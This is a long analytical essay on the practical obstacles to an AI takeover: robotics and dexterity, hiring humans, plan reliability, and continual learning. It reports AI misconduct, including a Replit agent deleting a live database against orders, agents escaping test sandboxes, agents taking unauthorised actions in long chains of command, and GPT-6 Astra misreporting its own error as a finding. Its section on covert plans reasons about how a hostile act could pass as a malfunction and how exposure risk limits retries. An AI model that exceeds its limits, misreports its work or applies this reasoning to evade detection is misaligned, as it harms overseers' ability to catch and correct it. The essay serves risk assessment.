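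The first principal component is much weaker support for the argument that an AI could improve itself at an ever-increasing rate. In the equation dI/dt = kI, I must be an ability that speeds up further improvement as it grows. The first principal component is a weighted average of test scores. It may reflect such an ability, or it may reflect a few companies spending more each year on every skill their customers want.

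Bostrom's idea of indirect reach would still hold if no single ability lifted every skill. An AI that had taken over its developers' work could train itself in one skill after another, as its developers do now. But each skill would take additional resources, data to learn from and some way to tell whether the AI was improving. Data and ways to measure improvement are plentiful for coding and mathematics. For keeping an ally's trust over several years, an AI might have to wait several years to find out whether its training had worked.

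## Physical skill and the need for hands

Physical skill is easier to test than loyalty, because anyone can see whether a robot has folded a towel. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could reach an adult's level at intelligence tests or checkers fairly easily, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. If this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, holds for future systems, an AI might be able to plan a takeover long before it could do simple manual tasks such as changing a light bulb, and would need somebody else to do the physical work.

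### Why folding a towel is hard

Moravec's own explanation was that evolution has worked on seeing and moving for about a billion years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that evolution can't have specified, connection by connection, how the brain grasps a cup. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take up 100 terabytes at one byte each, while the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, or 250,000 times less. Evolution must instead have produced a brain that learns such skills quickly and a body that suits them.

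Erdil thinks today's AI systems already use more computing power than a brain does and see far more data, so people's remaining advantages must come from better learning methods. He expects those methods to be best for skills that are old and that mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. This also explains why the paradox surprises us. People judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers surpass everyone else, and almost everyone walks well, so walking looks easy. One commenter had a simpler explanation, that nobody remembers learning to walk. That may be why walking feels easy, but it doesn't explain why it is hard for machines.

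Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He says nobody has tested it by taking a sample of tasks and plotting their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or close to hopeless for both, such as picking hit songs. If you leave those out, it will seem that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. He also thinks the paradox gives false comfort about robots. People used to cite computer vision as an example of it, until deep learning transformed the field around 2012.

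The argument about takeover depends only on AI being much better at some useful things, like writing code, than at others, like plumbing. Erdil's 2024 prediction that software engineering would be automated before plumbing has held up well so far. Narayanan is right that the paradox can't be used to predict which ability will come next, but the argument doesn't depend on a law that covers all tasks.

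If people learn physical skills more efficiently, AI could catch up by using more data, but robots have very little. Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a large model. A robot needs video together with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the largest such collection reported by then was about one year long. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but working out the exact movements of a person's fingers from a flat picture is extremely difficult.

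Simulation can provide practice without a real robot. Goldberg says this works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but not for handling objects, because a grip depends on small deformations and changes in friction that are very hard to measure or model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Soft objects are even harder, since a towel can crumple in countless ways. The humanoid robot company Figure therefore uses software that goes directly from camera images to robot movements, without an explicit model of the towel, as its *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes.

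Video also leaves out force. A person writing on a whiteboard presses just hard enough to leave a line without crushing the tip of the pen, but a film would show only where the pen went. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), several roboticists name this as a main reason why humanoid robots still can't manage every staircase and door. A robot can partly make up for poor control of force by moving slowly, which is why the most advanced ones dance gracefully but handle car parts very slowly.

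Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), describes a laboratory demonstration in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles and takes about four times as long, although she can still see everything. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks argues that machines learned to recognise speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to record and transmit sound and pictures, and that nobody has done this for touch. He expects profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

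Brooks, who has founded several robot companies, makes a good argument about touch, but robots do have some sense of it. Figure's *Scaling Helix* reports that an earlier version of the company's software received measurements of the forces the robot was applying. The fingertips of Figure's current robot can detect a weight of three grams, though its sense of touch is still far short of a human hand's.

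### What robots could do by late 2026

In September 2026, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its Figure 03 robot, controlled by new software called Helix 2.5, to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), called working in unseen places the "holy grail" of robotics. Figure hadn't collected any training data in those homes, and the objects were also new to the robot, though the three chores were not. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, in a blind evaluation. According to Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot completed the entire task.

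Figure ran the same test on a system with the same hardware and chore training but no general pretraining, and it succeeded only 9% of the time, or 8% according to Fox. The pretraining used Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. More than 90,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of activity every second. That comes to about 2,100 years of activity per year, so at this rate Index would take just under 50 years to reach Goldberg's 100,000, or less if the rate increased.

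The jump from 9% to 56% is good evidence that a robot can learn from recordings of people even though, as Goldberg might object, they don't contain a robot's motor commands. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家"考核家务"*, Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement by an amount that Figure could forecast very accurately. But a smooth drop in prediction error doesn't necessarily mean an equally smooth rise in the number of beds made.

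The chores were also fairly forgiving. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that folding towels takes little force at the wrist and no sensation in the fingers, and that errors of a centimetre or more do no harm. Holson's harder challenges for humanoids include hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Helix 2.5 was also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes one demonstration in which it took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

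Figure tested familiar chores in new places, whereas Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports on tasks for which the company had collected no demonstrations. When its researchers asked a robot running the π0.7 model to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used those instructions to train a higher-level program to give them in the person's place, and the robot got significantly better at the task on its own. After a long search, they found only two recordings in their own data of a robot closing an air fryer, and some related recordings in a public dataset. So π0.7 probably combined skills it had learned separately, which earlier robot models had rarely managed.

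The same model folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although Physical Intelligence had no recordings of those arms folding anything. It succeeded as often as human operators who were using the arms for the first time but had an average of 375 hours' practice at remote control. That is a respectable standard, though much lower than that of a person folding laundry by hand.

Language models that write code can also control a robot, which is how Playground found its correlation between coding and robotics. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested this with a simulated humanoid that had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep its notes and code. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a different room.

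| Model | Successes out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its destination every time. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes in playing tunes on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt at the laundry task ended with even one item in the washing machine. This pattern fits the explanation based on contact and soft materials better than the idea that all movement is hard. Goldberg's warning about simulators also applies here, so these results may be a poor guide to how the models would handle real dishes.

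Helix 2.5 and π0.7 can handle cloth because their makers trained them on a great many movements. This matters for the argument about general intelligence because the leading language models in November 2026 were far better at reasoning than either robot model but still couldn't load a washing machine. Language models may not have to learn physical skills themselves, since π0.7 takes instructions in ordinary language. An AI that was good at planning but lacked physical skill could tell a robot model what to do, much as the human coach did with the air fryer.

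### Working, learning and staying alive

"Embodiment" means having a body, such as a robot, through which a system senses and changes the physical world. People who say an AI needs embodiment may mean that it must do physical work, learn how the physical world behaves, or keep its own power stations and chip factories running without people. An AI could meet one of these needs without meeting the others.

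Somebody has to do the physical work, but it doesn't have to be the AI. Many of the machines for it already exist. The MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake told Quanta Magazine that today's robot hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person controls it remotely, so the main thing missing is control. If that's right, better software could make existing robots much more useful. But it wouldn't add more robots, and most of those now in factories repeat a single job, like welding car bodies.

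An AI can learn a great deal about the physical world without touching it. Brooks admits that he and most other researchers expected language to need some grounding in experience of the world, and that language models learned it without that grounding. They can explain how to change a tyre because millions of people have changed tyres and written about it. They have no such source for what nobody has written down or measured, such as how a tyre nut feels when its thread is about to strip.

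That gives an AI a reason to get more measurements, which doesn't necessarily require a body. Index, for example, consists of people's experience, which Figure gathers for its robots. An AI with enough money could organise something similar, or pay a laboratory to run its experiments.

Keeping the machinery running without people is much harder. In her debate with Lee, Cotra calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could keep growing without any human work, given factories, mines, chip plants and the robots that operate them. If a plague killed every human one day, the AIs would carry on.

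Robots that succeed 56% of the time with towels and beds are nowhere near self-sufficiency, but household chores are in some ways the wrong measure, because a factory, unlike a home, can change its layout to suit its robots. An earlier Figure robot handled more than 90,000 components at a BMW plant in South Carolina, according to Fox. But a power station or chip plant also has to deal with leaks, worn parts and jammed machines, and repairing them often takes a good sense of touch.

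### Hiring hands

AI agents can hire people to do physical work, which gives them the use of human hands and their 17,000 touch receptors. Since February 2026, they have been able to do this through RentAHuman, a website founded by Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, where agents advertise physical jobs and pay people to do them. More than 518,000 people had signed up by mid-February, according to a WIRED count cited in Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one offering $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. One agent that was helping to run a convention paid somebody to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

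That is almost 50 people for every advertisement, so an AI would have plenty of applicants. Getting the job done seems to have been harder, at least at first. Al Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that researchers could see only 83 profiles when the site claimed over 70,000 people, and that 30 people applied for a $40 job collecting a parcel, but it remained undone. A reporter spent two days looking for work there and earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

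These are early problems of a site that was a few weeks old, and they could disappear quickly. The company's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator describes newer trials, including a laundromat managed by AI, meant to show the company how agents hire and coordinate workers and recover from failures. The advertisements are also weak evidence of what an AI would do on its own initiative, because a person sets up each agent and may have decided what it should advertise.

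The errands are still enough to establish that an AI can pay a stranger to do something in the physical world. Bostrom's covert AI needs little more than this at the start. The case for hired labour becomes weaker as the work becomes more skilled or takes more people:

- **Paying** works best when the job is short, the worker already knows how to do it, and a photograph can prove it's finished. An AI that wants someone to mix two liquids can ask almost anyone. To get a jammed turbine going again, it needs one of a small number of engineers, who will want to know whose turbine it is.
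- **Persuading** could get people to do risky or unusual work that strangers would refuse. It also means telling them more.
- **Directing** offers the most hands. A company that makes an AI its manager gives it workers who already have the skills, the tools and a reason to turn up. They would follow its instructions as part of an ordinary job, with no need for secrecy unless the instructions were strange.

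An AI that directs people can also coach them, which would let it use less skilled workers. The air fryer experiment suggests how much a robot can do with spoken instructions, and a person with a phone and an earpiece should do considerably better. But coaching is a poor way to teach skills that depend on touch, and excellent advice over the phone would not make an untrained person a competent surgeon.

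### When the lack of hands matters

Whether an AI needs hands of its own depends on how far its takeover has progressed. The table follows the order of Bostrom's takeover story. The last stage, which he covers only briefly, is staying in control.

| Stage | Physical work | Who could do it | Does a lack of robots stop the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Building and running data centres | The developer's own staff | No |
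| Secret preparation | Errands, laboratory work, buying equipment | Paid strangers and contractors | No, but it causes delays and creates witnesses |
| Open bid for control | Guarding computers, operating weapons | Human allies, hijacked machines | Only if too few people help |
| Staying in control | Power, mining, chip-making, repairs | Tens of millions of workers | Yes, if those workers are dead or refuse |

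In the early stages, people have good reason to do the AI's physical work, because they built it and are making money from it. The AI depends on them most at the end. *A List of Lethalities* (2022) describes a scenario in which everyone on Earth suddenly dies, which a post on the AI Impacts blog calls suicide for the AI.

A defender of the scenario could reply that an AI wouldn't have to replace the whole economy on the first day. Solar panels work without staff and chips last for years, so an AI that had stockpiled both, along with some thousands of reliable robots, might only need to keep a few data centres going while it built more. But it would still have to make replacement chips before the old ones failed, which takes one of the longest supply chains there is. It would also need the reliable robots beforehand. They don't exist as of late 2026, so an AI that killed everyone now would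 be betting that it could invent them with whatever machines were left.

The lack of robots is a much smaller obstacle to an AI that takes control and leaves people alive. Like human rulers, it could tax, pay or threaten the workers who kept the power on. But it would depend on their obedience, and a strike by power workers could shut it down even if an army couldn't. Workers would lose that leverage once robots could do the work well, and robot companies are spending heavily on improving them. Figure alone has committed $3.5 billion to computing infrastructure, according to Fox.

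An AI's dependence on people also protects them only if the AI wants to survive and knows what it needs. An AI that misjudged how long its robots could keep the power grid running, or whose goal didn't require it to survive, might attack anyway.

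## Carrying out long plans and recovering from errors

An AI that attacked people without knowing how long its robots could keep the power on would have a bad plan. Good plans can also fail because of mistakes in carrying them out. Bostrom's strategizing superpower covers planning, but he doesn't separately list the ability to complete a long series of tasks without botching one.

A planner can plan a task well and still carry it out badly, because a plan can leave out details that matter to whoever does the work. "Move the database to the new server" is one line of a plan. Doing it can mean finding the right database, noticing that the copy stopped at 80%, working out why, and keeping the original until the copy works. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database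 although its instructions forbade it.

### The arithmetic of small errors

Suppose that a plan has 100 steps, that an AI gets each step right 99% of the time, and that a single failure ruins the plan. The chance of finishing is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

so an agent that rarely makes a mistake still fails almost two times out of three. Now suppose that it notices and repairs nine errors in ten before they do any harm. Only one step in 1,000 then goes wrong for good, and the chance of finishing is

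(1 − 0.01 × 0.1)^100 = 0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, and any unrepaired error ruins the plan. If it repairs none of its errors, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps. If it repairs nine in ten, it has the same chance of getting through 1,000.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to real agents, as Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts. Ord suggested that an agent has a constant risk of failing for every minute the task would take a person. Its chance of success would then have a half-life h, like a radioactive element:

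chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Task length here means how long the task takes a person. An agent with a half-life of two hours would succeed at half of two-hour tasks and a quarter of four-hour ones. It would reach 99% success only on tasks of less than two minutes. If this is right, an agent that often succeeds at a task is still very far from being reliable enough to trust with it.

### Failures come in clumps

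Both calculations assume that failures are independent, like coin tosses, but real failures aren't. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation group METR, describes repeated runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

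The difference matters a lot to anyone who plans to try more than once. The table compares an agent with a 50% chance at every task with one that follows the pattern of thirds, assuming a 50% chance at each task in the mixed third.

| Outcome | 50% chance at every task | Pattern of thirds |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Four attempts all succeed | 6% | 35% |
| At least one of four attempts succeeds | 94% | 65% |

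The agent that follows the pattern of thirds is much more consistent, but it gains much less from trying again and can't solve more than two thirds of the tasks however often it tries. The true limit is probably a little higher. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task would fail all six runs about half the time, so some of the "impossible" third may only be very hard.

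GPT-5 wasn't unusual. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Zhao also cites a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that requiring four successes in a row instead of one shrinks the length of task an agent can manage half the time by a factor of about 2.4. Under Ord's constant risk, it would have shrunk by a factor of four.

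In February 2026, Ord himself abandoned the constant-risk model and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. That would be good news for an AI with a long plan, because the risk would be highest at the start. Zhao argues that the data can't show that the risk falls. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The average success rate would be 55% on two-hour tasks, 38% on four-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. A single half-life that gave 55% at two hours would give only 9% at eight. The risk therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within every task, because the long tasks that the agent completes are almost all easy ones.

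Repeated runs help to separate the two explanations. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If succeeding twice is more likely, the risk must be rising as the task goes on. Zhao found this pattern for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data, which suggests that errors compound. In the newer data, it held for three of the five models that Zhao could test in the same way, and for none of the ten strongest when the analysis used only tasks that people had been timed on. Zhao notes that a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an AI, which could also explain the pattern. Settling the matter would require testing agents on longer and shorter versions of the same task.

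### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the AI is predicted to complete with a given probability. METR starts by paying skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and a program scores the results. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success p to the human time t:

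ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The constant α reflects the agent's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a probability of 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). An agent with α = 4.9 and β = 0.7 has a horizon of 2^7, or 128 minutes. At 80% the left side is ln 4, and the same agent's horizon is about 32 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The people METR times are new to the task, like freelancers, so the measure leaves out work that draws on long experience in one workplace. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent could replace an experienced employee for two hours.

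METR doesn't report a horizon for 99% success because measuring it would require a great many very short tasks. It expects the trend at that level to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other. If so, general progress makes agents more dependable at tasks of any given length. But nobody has measured the 99% horizon, which would matter most to an AI with only one chance.

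Agents soon became too capable for the existing tasks to measure well. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By May, it was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### Fast progress where a program can check the answer

METR's next update came out in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and the models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design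 new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A likely reason is how developers train these models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, so it works best where a computer can check a result at once, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when nobody will know for months whether a decision was right. A bid for power would include both kinds of work. An AI finds out immediately whether it has broken into a computer, but it may not learn for a long time whether a security officer has become suspicious.

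In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI describes a similar unevenness in the agents that help with its own AI research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that these agents had a success rate of 79% on checking training runs and 46% on unaided research tasks lasting two to four hours, but a failure rate of 75% on complex code for running models.

Critics have mostly challenged the individual horizons rather than the trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it hardly rises between two minutes and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.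 They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they note that for 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

ErnestScribbler (2026) examined that kind of uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3. At the rate of progress METR measured, that error equals only about four months of progress.

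Tidy tasks are a bigger problem than bad timing. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. To estimate the gap, the writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths that OpenAI and Google observe internally, at 80% success, with the lengths expected from extending METR's chart. The expected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's task lengths also grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart suggests.

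A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. If performance on real work improved as fast as performance on the tests, a gap that large would only delay a capable agent. If it improves more slowly, as Naam says, the delay keeps growing. His comparison is rough, though, because he estimated the METR horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and most of them probably lie in the range where METR doesn't trust its own measurements.

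### Reliability and accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues think that average success rates hide most of what a user needs to know, and that AI researchers should learn from industries where failure kills people. The US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and car-making, Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts:

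- Consistency means getting the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when an agent repeats a task.
- Robustness is how much of its success rate an agent keeps when a tool breaks down, a date format changes or a user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Safety covers how often an agent breaks the rules and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

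They measure these with twelve metrics. Outcome consistency, for example, is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that the agent always solves scores 1, and so does one that it never solves. A task that it solves half the time scores 0. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average would hide rare disasters.

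Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose quickly but reliability improved only a little, and models from all the leading developers had similar scores.

Part of the lag may come from the metrics. If an agent's chance of success on every task rose from 20% to 60%, its outcome consistency would fall from 0.36 to 0.04, although most people would call the agent more reliable. The six co-authors also include Narayanan and Kapoor, who have argued that AI is a normal technology, and the result suits their case. However, outcome consistency is only one of several components of the score, and it's hard to explain away an agent that fails when a database lists its columns in a different order.

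### Epoch's trial of real work

Newer models have the same trouble with ordinary office work. In the October trial by Hong and colleagues, the best models scored 65% on a scale where 100% meant Epoch could safely hand the task over. No model in Hong's November trial was good enough for that either.

One failure in the October trial shows why catching errors is a skill of its own. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set too low a limit on the length of their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It could see the blanks, but it presented them as an important finding about what the models could do instead of recognising its own mistake. In the arithmetic above, an AI that repairs nine errors in ten does almost as well as one that makes none, but it has to recognise an error before it can repair it.

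Hong and colleagues point out that when a model scores 65%, a person still has to find and fix every mistake. Models do become good enough at individual tasks, however. The team dropped a simple chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Models differ more on longer tasks. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on 18 models tested on simulated nine-hour workdays, in which they had to handle changing duties and follow company rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the models completed fewer than 20%. If Fable 5.2's failures were independent from day to day, it would complete a five-day week without one about 16% of the time. They probably aren't independent, so the true figure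 is likely higher.

### One chance, with people watching

In office work, a reviewer can send back a flawed chart before it does serious harm. A bid for power would be harder in three ways.

An AI can't rehearse a whole takeover. It could practise parts of one, such as breaking into its own copy of a program, but its success rates would come from conditions unlike those of the real attempt. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is meaningful only for stated operating conditions, and that the evidence for it expires when the conditions or the system change.

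The opponents would also react. Models have become good at long games. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. A run takes hundreds of decisions and one lost battle ends it, so this is good evidence that models can avoid a fatal mistake for a long time. But the monsters in the game mostly follow set patterns and don't share what they learn with each other. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave out attacks by adversaries, so their reliability scores probably overstate how well agents would do against people who wanted them to fail.

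The worst errors would be those that give the plan away. An AI can repair a broken file, but it can't make a guard forget what he has seen. Suppose a secret plan takes 1,000 actions, each with a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it. The plan would stay secret 37% of the time, however good the AI is at repairing errors. To have a 90% chance of keeping the plan secret, the AI would need to cut the risk to about one in 10,000 per action.

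That calculation assumes that people understand what they've seen. Today's agents make so many blunders that a hostile act could easily pass for one more. Pan and colleagues list several tests of hacking ability, run with some safeguards turned off, in which agents got past the limits on their test environment and affected real systems. The companies involved went on developing agents. An unreliable AI might therefore survive being caught several times, if each incident looked like a malfunction and people didn't start watching it more closely.

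### Many attempts and cheap failures

A defender of Bostrom's list can answer that an AI doesn't need to be reliable if failed attempts don't set it back. For example, thousands of copies could search for flaws in software, and it wouldn't matter if 99% of them found nothing.

Whether this works depends on what a failure costs. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, exposes the AI with probability x, and otherwise fails without anyone noticing. If the AI keeps trying until it either succeeds or is exposed, its chance of success is

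s / (s + x)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 5% chance of exposure, a single attempt almost always fails, but an AI that can keep trying until it succeeds or is exposed succeeds half the time. It succeeds 91% of the time if the chance of exposure is only 0.5% per attempt, and 20% of the time if that chance is 20%. Trying more often can therefore make up for a low success rate, but not for a high risk of exposure.

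Some parts of a takeover suit this approach much better than others:

| Activity | Can the AI retry it? | Would anyone notice a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for flaws in a copy of some software | Yes, as often as it likes | No |
| Breaking into a live network | Several times | Sometimes |
| Recruiting a human helper | With someone else | Possibly, if the person talks |
| Open attack | Probably not | Yes |

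The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model often aren't. Pan and colleagues report experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their individual failure rates underestimates the chance that they all fail. As in the pattern of thirds, if no copy of a model can do a task, adding more copies won't help. Copies that check each other's work have the same weakness, because a checker may share the blind spot that caused the mistake. Different instructions, tools or models would help, though an AI that brought in other models would have to trust them.

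Large teams also bring the risk that agents will exceed their orders. In some of the experiments that Pan and colleagues describe, longer chains of command among agents led to more unauthorised actions, even when the longer chains got more work done. Such actions are a nuisance for a company, but if an AI is trying to stay hidden, a single one might expose it and all its subordinates.

A gradual takeover needs much less reliability than a sudden one. In Karnofsky's scenario, where companies put AIs to work throughout the economy, failures matter little because people expect them and pay to have them corrected. An AI only has to be good enough to keep its job, and its employers would help it improve. An AI that wanted to act suddenly could wait until it was more dependable, since time horizons are growing tenfold a year. But much of that growth comes from new models, and the AI's makers might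 replace it with one that had different goals.

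## Learning on the job

An AI that spent a year learning how a company works would lose that knowledge if its makers replaced it. Today's language models usually lose what they learn much sooner. Their weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed while people use them, so what a model learns in one session is gone by the next unless somebody saves a record of it.

Forgetting each task could seriously handicap an AI in a bid for power. A politician or company boss relies on contacts, on local knowledge such as who really makes the decisions in a particular office, and on judgement gained from watching plans fail. An AI that forgot each task would start the next one as a newcomer. METR's time horizons provide little evidence about this handicap, because its tasks suit newcomers.

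Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known version of the argument that language models don't learn on the job in a June 2025 essay. Patel (2025) had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated their work five out of ten. His human editors became extremely good because they noticed small things and thought about what his audience liked, but the models did not improve. He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing notes for the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker after reading them.

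Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the gap in *A Definition of AGI*. Drawing on a standard theory of human intelligence, they divided the mental abilities of a well-educated adult into ten and gave each a tenth of the total score. One is long-term memory storage, which they test with requests such as naming a person the AI met yesterday. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weights hide how much that zero matters. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that an AI with 90% overall and no long-term memory would suffer from "amnesia".

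They regard long inputs and external search as workarounds that hide the weakness. That is reasonable if the aim is to define human-like intelligence, but a workaround that worked would be good enough for a takeover.

### Four ways to remember

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether AI agents improve with experience, describes all the mechanisms with one equation:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

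Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for anything it stores outside them, such as notes, and e for its latest experience. U is the procedure that turns experience into changes. Most current agents change only s.

**Long context** means keeping the whole record of the work in the model's input. It preserves details that nobody thought to write down, so a model can learn a writer's taste from a few corrected paragraphs. But the input has a maximum length, long inputs are expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the method fails for work that takes days or weeks. Agents therefore compress old material into summaries. Patel found that after summarizing, Anthropic's Claude Code would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

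**Notes and memory files** last as long as someone keeps them. They work well for facts, such as a supplier's phone number or a bank's password policy, but they hold only what the writer thought was important and could put into words, which is Patel's point about the saxophone.

**Retrieval** searches a large store of records and gives the model the ones that look relevant. The store can be practically unlimited, but the model may miss something it didn't know to search for, and the search may return facts that are no longer true.

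**Updating the weights** can store skills that are hard to put into words. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new badly damages a model's earlier abilities. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, both starting at zero, and its first task is to make them add up to 2. Training moves both to 1. The second task is to make the first weight equal 3, so training raises it to 3 and leaves the other at 1. The weights now add up to 4, so the model fails the first task. Weights of 3 and −1 would have satisfied both tasks, and training would have found them if it had included the first task alongside the second.

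Practising old material in this way is one of the standard remedies. Others protect the weights that matter most to earlier skills, or freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights. These methods can work well in narrow systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) compared ways of updating models that predict when Bosch's machines need maintenance, using data from 25 product configurations introduced over five years. Methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary retraining on the new data.

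### Do agents improve with experience?

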